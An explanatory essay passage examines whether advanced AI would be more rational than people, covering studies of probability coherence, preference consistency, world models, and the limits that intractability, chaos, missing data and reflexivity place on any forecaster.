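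Another commenter pointed out that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best policy. A poker player who always bluffed with the same hands would soon lose to anyone who noticed. The objection doesn't apply to the science questions, which have one right answer, but it would matter if someone applied the ratio to diplomacy or war.

### Whether probabilities fit together

The premise that a machine's picture of the world would be more consistent is mainly about coherence, and early language models were often incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models for several related probabilities and checked them against the rules that connect them. The answers often broke these rules, in the same systematic ways that people's answers do. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most near the middle of the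 scale and least near the ends, as people's do.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence in a model's forecasts of real events as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. This resembles a Dutch book, except that the bookmaker adjusts its prices as people trade, which limits how much anyone can win. If the model gives 60 per cent both to an event happening and to it not happening, a trader can be sure of making about 4 cents in a market with a one-dollar subsidy.

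A model fails a check if the guaranteed profit is 1 cent or more, so a model that gives 55 per cent to both an event and its opposite only just fails. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100 per cent. Probabilities of 50 and 55 per cent allow a guaranteed profit of about a quarter of a cent, while 6 and 99 per cent allow over 2 cents, though both pairs add up to 105. Paleka and colleagues found that models with better consistency scores also tended to have better Brier scores. This is useful because a consistency score is available immediately, without waiting for the outcomes needed to calculate a Brier score.

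A test of 2026 models suggests that the best of them are now much more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether a model's direct estimate of a probability matches the one implied by its other answers. Suppose a model is given an informant's track record and estimates a 70 per cent chance that he is careful. It also estimates that his latest report is 90 per cent likely to be true if he is careful and 50 per cent likely if he is careless. Together, these estimates imply that the report is 78 per cent likely to be true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78), so a direct estimate of 85 per cent would be inconsistent with them.

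Potash put every question in a separate conversation, so that a model could not copy its earlier answers. He measured the gaps in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On that scale the gap between 78 and 85 per cent is about 0.47.

| Model | Average self-contradiction | Average distance from the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
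| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were inconsistent by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model than Opus, did about three times worse on the log-odds scale. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when a made-up problem supplied every number. They were less coherent when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" and the claim depended on several other claims. On those questions, Haiku's average gap reached 0.80.

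Potash also separated incoherence from poor repeatability by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, so asking each question only once would not have distinguished them. But most of GLM's gap changed from one wording to the next, so averaging over wordings would shrink it, while more of Gemini's gap persisted under every wording.

Each model's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on questions with a big contradiction between its answers as on questions with almost none. Potash notes that this link is partly automatic, because when two answers that should match are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong.

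But coherence did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's two ways of reaching an answer differed by no more than 0.08 on average, while its direct answer was off from the true probability by 0.34. Both must often have been wrong in the same direction, so removing the remaining contradictions would have improved its accuracy only a little. Some of this error was unavoidable, since nobody can recover an exact probability from the word "usually". GLM 5.3 was slightly less consistent than Grok 4.7 but slightly more accurate.

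Models that reasoned longer were not consistently more or less coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while Gemini, GLM and Grok used between 4,400 and 7,200. The comparison used only 95 problems, and the models ran at different effort settings, so their ranking could easily change. It also compares products from five or six companies rather than one model at several sizes, so it is weak evidence that capability itself produces coherence.

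### Whether preferences fit together

The strongest claim that coherence grows with scale concerns preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and made each model choose the one it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked option A would count as indifferent.

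They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, expressed as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. If one outcome has a mean of 1 and another a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. The better these utilities predict choices that the researchers did not use to fit them, the more orderly the model's preferences are.

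The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Circular preferences, like those of the man who kept swapping pizza slices, became rarer. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

Critics doubt that this reveals what a model would do. *Do LLMs have desires* argues that people show what they value by working for it, and that a choice between two sentences gives a model no chance to do so. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond such choices in one test. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so just over 60 per cent of the time, which is far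 above chance, but the utilities did not predict many of their choices. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* accepts that models have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but says that the strength of these preferences, and probably their direction, changes with how the question is framed.

The forced choice also hides the gaps in preference that Thornley thinks a capable agent could have. The woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would have to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. To detect a gap, they would have had to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still had no preference.

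These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who measured variation that Mazeika and colleagues partly averaged away. To test how well the utilities fitted, Mazeika and colleagues compared them with the option each model chose more often. A model that chose the parrot in six attempts out of ten could pass as easily as one that chose it every time. Hägele and colleagues would have counted the other four attempts as variance. They also studied only errors on tasks with a right answer, whereas Mazeika and colleagues studied all of a model's choices between outcomes that had none. A model's preferences could therefore become more orderly while its few remaining chemistry mistakes became more scattered.

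### Keeping to one aim

There is much less evidence about steadiness, although arguments about machines that pursue goals depend on it most. One result in *Utility Engineering* suggests that orderly preferences might not be enough to make a system steady. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models fitted this kind of curve better.

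Economists also see this pattern in people, and it can lead to broken plans. Suppose a model divides every sum by 1 plus a tenth of the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, because the larger sum is worth only about $682 to it today. If both payments are five years further off, they are worth about $143 and $183, so it plans to wait for the larger one. When the five years are up, it will switch to the $1,000, even though its preferences at any one moment are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about choices with an immediate option, so they didn't observe this kind of reversal.

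*The Hot Mess of AI* compares separate attempts at a task, and the team says in a reply to RobertM that they did not study whether errors within a single attempt are related. An agent could fail in the same way each time because it always forgets its instructions halfway through, and this would count as bias in the ratio. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes testing for forgetting by repeating the important information to the agent just before the decision that went wrong. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost track of the information. If not, the tester could let it ask for more facts, and only failures that remained after that would point to bad values. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the scatter in long tasks, but reports no results.

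Some critics expect commercial pressure to make systems more consistent, because companies want systems that can work on one problem for a long time, and a system that kept losing its aim couldn't do that. This is a good reason to expect more steadiness within an assigned task, but a weaker reason to expect all of a system's activities to serve one purpose. A commenter on RobertM's post suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. Another replies that Sohl-Dickstein's survey confused having a simple goal with having parts that don't work against each other. A company with many goals may score badly on simplicity and still waste little effort on internal conflict.

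A system that wastes a lot of effort could still achieve more than a less capable system that is more consistent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein himself estimates an agent's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 90, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies 30 per cent has 300.

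## Predicting events and understanding causes

A machine could predict events more accurately than people do and still have a false model of what causes them. Nobody may notice the error until conditions change.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind from taxi journeys in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, worked out the shortest route for each and wrote the routes as lists of directions, such as "north, east, east". They then trained a neural network, without giving it a map, to predict the next direction in a list, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

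The network found the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of new journeys, but another test suggested that it had not worked out the street plan. Vafa and colleagues compared different routes to the same intersection. A driver heading for Central Park has the same streets open to her at an intersection whether she reached it from the south or the west, but the network often treated such cases differently. It scored 0.10 on this test, where a correct map would score 1.

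The fault became obvious when Vafa and colleagues added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. This fell to 69 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8 per cent with a 10 per cent chance.

A network trained on random routes through the city did much better, giving valid routes 97 per cent of the time even when half its turns were detours. It had also seen about thirty times as many routes, which may explain part of its success. Yet when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its directions, they found streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They got a much more accurate map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. So a system can cope with a lot of disruption even when its map of the city is wrong.

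Counting correct next steps is a weak test of understanding. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game of Connect 4 played on a grid 1,000 rows high until the grid is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness. It solved every seating puzzle in one test, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Potash's tests suggest that 2026 models contradict themselves much less, although he tested probabilities, not puzzles or maps.

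### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. His description predicted their positions precisely but did not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later proposed that two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, which also explains many things unrelated to planets.

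Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to estimate the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its estimates. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on the distance between the bodies. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

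A likely reason is that training rewards a network only for predicting the next item. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When asked to reconstruct the board, these networks often got it wrong, but their incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones.

The input format also handicapped the orbit network unnecessarily. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training. Their network's internal activity then encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly. When they gave it only a planet's last two positions, it encoded the force instead. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions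 are enough to predict the next one, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

But the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because it drew on up to 100 past positions and small errors affected it less. Judged only on accuracy, Kepler's approach would therefore have beaten Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. They also knew in advance, from Newton's laws, that two positions would be enough. A researcher studying wars or financial crises has no such law to guide the design of a network.

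### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

A world model here means an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its environment will behave. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one. Under those assumptions, AI systems can't become very capable without a good world model, though the taxi and orbit experiments might suggest otherwise.

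The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to discover that figure. He asks the robot to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most 50 times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than 50 times. A competent robot turns left. The observer repeats the offer with lower and lower numbers in place of 50, and the robot starts turning right when the number drops below about 30. He can conclude that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. The robot could not have chosen so well unless its choices contained that information.

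Let P be the true probability of some change in the environment, and n the largest number of steps in the agent's goals. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is within 0.7 points. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which include many of the events that worry governments. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with n at 101 could treat it as impossible, or as nearly six times as likely as it is, and still be competent by this standard.

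Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random. The result also depends on the agent having goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model.

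*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The theorem still assumes that probabilities do not change, which is a serious limitation in politics. Sanctions that deterred a government last year may not deter it once it has found new customers for its oil.

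The taxi experiment is compatible with the theorem. The network trained on shortest routes predicted well in familiar conditions but failed on most journeys with frequent detours, so it lacked the competence that the theorem requires. A superintelligence would have to pursue goals that take many steps in virtually all domains, so it would probably need good models of them. Richens and colleagues infer that building a very general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

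Even a perfect model of this kind can leave out causes. Suppose hostile broadcasts and troop movements always increase in the same week. An agent could predict both and use those predictions to achieve its goals without knowing whether either causes the other. But if a saboteur silences the transmitters, the agent needs to know whether the broadcasts cause the troop movements to predict whether the troops will stop too. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

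### Theories that run ahead of the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that prediction from past data can't produce genuinely new knowledge. On their account, an AI system's confidence in a claim is proportional to the support for it in the system's training data. People can believe something that the data do not yet support, work out what would have to be true, and run experiments that produce the missing data. They call this gap between belief and available data a data-belief asymmetry and consider it essential to discovery.

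In one thought experiment, a language model is trained on everything that people had written by 1633. If asked whether the Earth moves around the Sun, it would repeat the majority view and call Galileo deluded, because its only measure of truth is how often a claim appears. It would be more likely to endorse astrology than the Earth's motion.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. The Wright brothers still believed flight was possible, and they divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. They used their theory to decide which facts to look for, so they studied how birds positioned their wings in a turn rather than how much birds weighed. They built a wind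 tunnel, found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high, and flew in 1903.

This is a good account of how the Wrights worked, but it does not show that they had to believe more than the evidence supported. LeConte's data concerned animals that flap their wings, so they were weak evidence about machines with engines. An idea can also be worth testing even if it is probably wrong. An experiment with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth doing if success would be worth 100 times what the experiment costs, so a machine could decide to build the wind tunnel without overestimating the chance of success.

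Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example with hindsight, and that it is hard to know in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. A fair test would also count the people who ignored the evidence and were wrong.

The 1633 example depends on the assumption that a model can only count claims. In 1627 Kepler had published planetary tables that were based on a Sun-centred system and were more accurate than their rivals. A model that judged theories by their predictions could have favoured the minority view. Developers now train models to get answers right as well as to imitate text. Felin and Holweg also cited a set of puzzles by the researcher François Chollet as a test of whether a machine could solve problems it had not seen before. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified scores of about 98 per cent on the original version. Felin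 and Holweg were describing the systems of early 2024, and they acknowledged that later ones might reason as people do.

Erik Larson made a related argument in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Larson argues that understanding depends on abduction, that deduction and induction can't replace it, and that nobody knows how to program it. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, means guessing what would explain a surprising fact. American analysts did this in 2021 when they inferred that Russia was going to invade Ukraine, because intercepted messages described actions that made little sense otherwise. Language models now offer explanations for almost anything, so the dispute is about whether they can find good ones that nobody has already written down.

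Open problems in mathematics are a fairly clean test because a model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said results without such a proof could contain errors. Even when a proof passes, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about and that the result is new.

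If even a modest share of these results are correct, the claim that such systems can only restate what people have written is wrong. Felin and Holweg allowed for flukes, but luck would not produce a large number of valid proofs. They could still defend their view that formulating a problem takes a higher form of intelligence than solving one. People formulated the Navier–Stokes problem, and it was famous long before any AI system attempted it.

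It is less clear how far success in mathematics carries over to politics. A system working on a theorem can try thousands of ideas and reject the bad ones immediately. No program could check an analyst's theory about Putin's intentions, and the analyst could compare it with events only after the missiles had landed. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, and predicts that organisations' use of AI for strategy will depend on verification and governance as well as capability.

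### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

Besides forecasting events, governments usually need to know what their own actions would change. In 2021 the US government had to judge both whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether sending weapons to Ukraine would make an invasion less likely.

A plain forecast gives the probability of a recession next year. A conditional forecast gives that probability if the Democrats win the election. A causal forecast estimates how much a Democratic victory would itself raise or lower the probability. The table shows 200 made-up elections held under a Republican president, in which voters tend to vote against his party when the economy is weak.

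| Economy before the election | Winner | Elections | Followed by a recession | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Democrats | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Weak | Republicans | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Strong | Democrats | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Strong | Republicans | 75 | 15 | 20% |

A recession follows 50 of the 100 Democratic victories and 30 of the 100 Republican ones, so the correct conditional forecasts are 50 and 30 per cent. The forecasts differ because Democrats win more often when a recession is already likely. Among elections with the same starting economy, a recession is equally likely whichever party wins, so a voter who concluded from the forecasts that Democrats cause recessions would be wrong.

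One way to make a causal forecast is to split the cases by everything else that matters, as the table does for the economy. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster to work through but easy for a machine. The machine would still need to choose the right factors. Its answer could be wrong if it left out a war that affected both the vote and the economy, or if it held constant something that the election itself had changed, such as business confidence. Felin and Holweg have a point here, because choosing the factors takes a theory of what causes what, whether the theory comes from a person or a machine.

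Causal forecasts are also hard to score. A plain forecast gets a Brier score once the year is over, but a conditional one gets a score only if its condition comes true. A causal forecast for a single election can't be scored, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won. By 2026 the best AI forecasters were matching top human ones on ordinary questions, but those results can't show whether the systems would be equally good at advising a government on what to do.

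Limited evidence suggests that conditional questions are harder for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, tested models on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement and think that AI systems still trail the best superforecasters on these questions, but they have not published a newer comparison.

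To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as an alliance, and replay it many times from that point. They can then compare an AI system's forecast of the effect with what happens with and without the change. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the gap between a system's plain and causal forecasts might be similar in both. The main doubt is that Freeciv's rules stay fixed, whereas real governments can change the rules or learn of a forecast and act to defeat it.

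## Limits that bind any mind in a complex world

The argument for machine rationality also assumes that enough of a complex world is knowable for better reasoning to matter. If a crisis depended on events that no amount of thought could foresee, a superintelligence would do little better than a good analyst.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, discuss these limits in terms of headroom, the distance between human performance and the best possible performance. Headroom can be small because people already do a task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that even unlimited intelligence would not do it well. They argue that some tasks are of the second kind, though many others have ample headroom.

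An obstacle that limits how well any mind can perform does not always shrink a machine's potential advantage over people. Suppose people answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and the best possible mind would answer 90. An obstacle that lowers the best possible score to 65 and leaves people at 60 cuts the machine's potential advantage from 30 points to 5. If the same obstacle also lowers people's score to 35, the potential advantage is still 30 points. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that complexity and uncertainty put optimal performance out of reach. In early 2024 he saw no positive evidence that language models reasoned better than people under uncertainty, but he considered it feasible that they could.

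### Too many possibilities to check

A reasoner who followed probability theory exactly would need a probability for every combination of facts that might be true. With n yes-or-no questions, there are 2ⁿ combinations. An analyst with 40 such questions about the Russian army, such as whether a certain unit has fuel, faces about a trillion combinations. With 300 questions, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Because each extra question doubles the number, a machine a million (roughly 2²⁰) times faster could handle only about 20 more questions in the same time.

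Researchers avoid such lists by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts directly influence which others. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even a good approximation is NP-hard in general. A superintelligence would run on a computer, so these results apply to it too.

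These results concern the worst cases, however, and many real problems have a structure that makes them easy. Suppose an order to attack passes down a chain of 100 officers, and each officer's chance of getting it depends only on whether the one before him got it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) combinations of officers who did and did not receive the order. But one can work down the chain and calculate each officer's chance from the previous officer's, which takes four multiplications per link, or about 400 in all.

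Approximation also works more often than the general result suggests. Chavez and Cooper's *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* calls the general problem "almost certainly intractable" but presents a method that gives efficient approximations in many circumstances. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) pointed out that their hardness result holds for networks that may contain probabilities extremely close to 0, and showed that efficient approximation is possible when every probability stays well away from 0.

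This suggests that rare events could be harder to reason about. A simple way to approximate a probability is to simulate the network many times and keep only the runs that match the evidence. If the evidence turns up in one run in a million, it takes about a million runs to get one match, although more sophisticated methods can do better.

Finding the best overall explanation can be harder still. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating the single most probable explanation remains NP-hard even when no probability is close to 0. Analysts often want such an explanation to cover the tanks, the medical supplies and the intercepted messages together.

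CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes that the only way to deal with intractability is to simplify the problem. People already do this and a machine would have to as well, but some simplifications are much better than others. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any computer could list. In 2016 the program AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by examining only promising moves and estimating which positions were good. Intractability therefore limits every mind, but it doesn't hold a machine to the human level. Go is a somewhat favorable example for machines, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can test its shortcuts by playing millions of games against itself.

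### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Let e₀ be the error in measuring the starting state, d the number of days in which the error doubles, and E the error at which a forecast becomes useless. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. If the error doubles every two days, a thousandfold better measurement adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Forecasting a whole further year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can amplify it to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

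Pinball is an everyday example of how chaos limits prediction. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. A player who knew the position to within a tenth of a millimetre at the start would be unsure of it by more than six centimetres after four collisions. Measuring a million times more precisely would let her predict only eight or nine more collisions.

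Forecasting the atmosphere may be even harder than the formula suggests. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so the smaller the initial error, the sooner it doubles. Suppose that halving the error adds two days to a forecast, halving it again adds one day, and halving it a third time adds half a day. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds four days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and for decades most have put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

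Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of more precise runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. These adjustments were possible only because Vonich and Hakim already knew the later weather. They claimed that such starting states exist, but left open whether anyone could find them in advance.

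The adjusted starting states might also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes instead of describing the atmosphere better. When Vonich and Hakim used them in another network, Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. Across 36 forecasts, this reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting states. They now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought, because they can't separate genuine correction from overfitting.

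In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that learned weather models also differ from the atmosphere in lacking the butterfly effect, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The absence seems to help the models forecast large weather patterns. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to add errors. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where networks trained on every variable were worse at forecasting the large ones than networks trained without the small ones.

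Weather forecasting also shows how people can mistake a limit on one method for a limit on the task itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data, yet AI models trained on about 40 years now rival the best physics-based forecasts. The estimate applied to finding a past day almost identical to today and copying what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to another.

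None of this work has produced a real forecast of a particular storm a month ahead, and many of the models can't run that long without trouble. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and sorted those that failed by whether they became unstable, drifted or stopped following the seasonal cycle.

So chaos greatly narrows the gap between a superintelligence and humans in predicting particular events far ahead. Neither a superintelligence nor a meteorologist could say much more about the weather on a given day next spring than what spring is usually like. The superintelligence could still forecast much better two or three weeks ahead. Heninger and Johnson also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns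 in them that people have missed. Predicting from statistics fails when the statistics change unpredictably.

It is less clear whether chaos makes people unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that no intelligence could predict some things about human brains. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but they treat whether the whole brain does as an unsolved question. A lot of behaviour is predictable in any case. For example, a commuter will probably catch her usual train on Monday even though her neurons may be chaotic.

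### Facts that nobody recorded

A forecast can also fail because the data leave out what matters. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017. They had data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the family struggled to pay for necessities. The organisers gave each team the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring.

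Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used sophisticated machine learning. The best models accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other outcomes. At 20 per cent, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every family. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best models. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the different methods mostly got the same families badly wrong.

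Two kinds of error could explain this apparently low ceiling. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families for a study published in 2024. Some of the error was irreducible with the data at hand, because something important happened after the child turned nine or because the survey had never asked about it. The rest was learning error, which arises when a method has too few examples to find the existing patterns. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so learning error could have been large. A superintelligence with a better understanding of family life might have reduced the learning error, but it could not have deduced a car accident that happened after the last survey.

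Richer data seem to help. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues reported training a network called life2vec on Danish national registers, which record jobs, incomes, addresses and health care for millions of people. It was about 11 per cent better than the next best method at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Other methods came fairly close with the same registers, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of the Danish records than for that of the new algorithm, though early death is a different outcome from school grades.

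When everyone has the same poor data, a superintelligence may have very little room to outperform humans. It would have more room if it could collect its own data. A phone call to one of the families would have revealed a lost job that the 13,000 variables did not include, and knowing whom to call is part of making sense of the world. But some facts, such as a decision a leader has yet to make, don't exist when the forecaster needs them.

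### People who react to forecasts

Governments, investors and voters, unlike storms, react to predictions about themselves. This is called reflexivity, and it can make a correct public forecast impossible.

Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance if the threatened country does nothing and a 20 per cent chance if it mobilises. The country will mobilise only if a respected forecaster publishes a figure above 50 per cent. Any figure above 50 per cent makes the true chance 20 per cent, and any other figure leaves it at 80, so no figure she publishes can be right, however intelligent she is. If she publishes 80 per cent and no attack comes, she gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, although her forecast may have prevented a war.

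Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if people's reaction to a forecast changes continuously with the figure announced, at least one figure will still be accurate after it is published. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is 10 per cent plus eight-tenths of whatever probability a forecaster announces, because worried customers withdraw their money. If she announces 50 per cent, the chance becomes 10 + 40 = 50 per cent. Her forecast is accurate, but publishing it has made the bank five times as likely to fail.

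Reflexivity limits the accuracy of a system's published forecasts much more than it limits the system's power. A system that kept its forecast to itself would know that the attack had an 80 per cent chance of happening. If it also knew how the threatened country would react to each published figure, it could choose one that made the attack more or less likely.

People's reactions also make old data misleading. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, was a celebrated example of what large datasets could do, but its predictions turned out to be poor. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, attributes this partly to advertisements that influenced what people searched for and partly to changes in Google's search algorithms. He argues more generally that patterns in past data are a bad guide to tipping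 points in society, and that an explanatory model with a little of the right data often does better.

An opponent can go further and deliberately act at random. Nobody can expect to win more than a third of the rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a player who chooses by rolling a die. Without the die, most people fall into patterns that a machine could exploit. A government facing a much better predictor could protect itself by randomising some decisions, such as the timing of patrols, but this would be a poor way to choose its allies.

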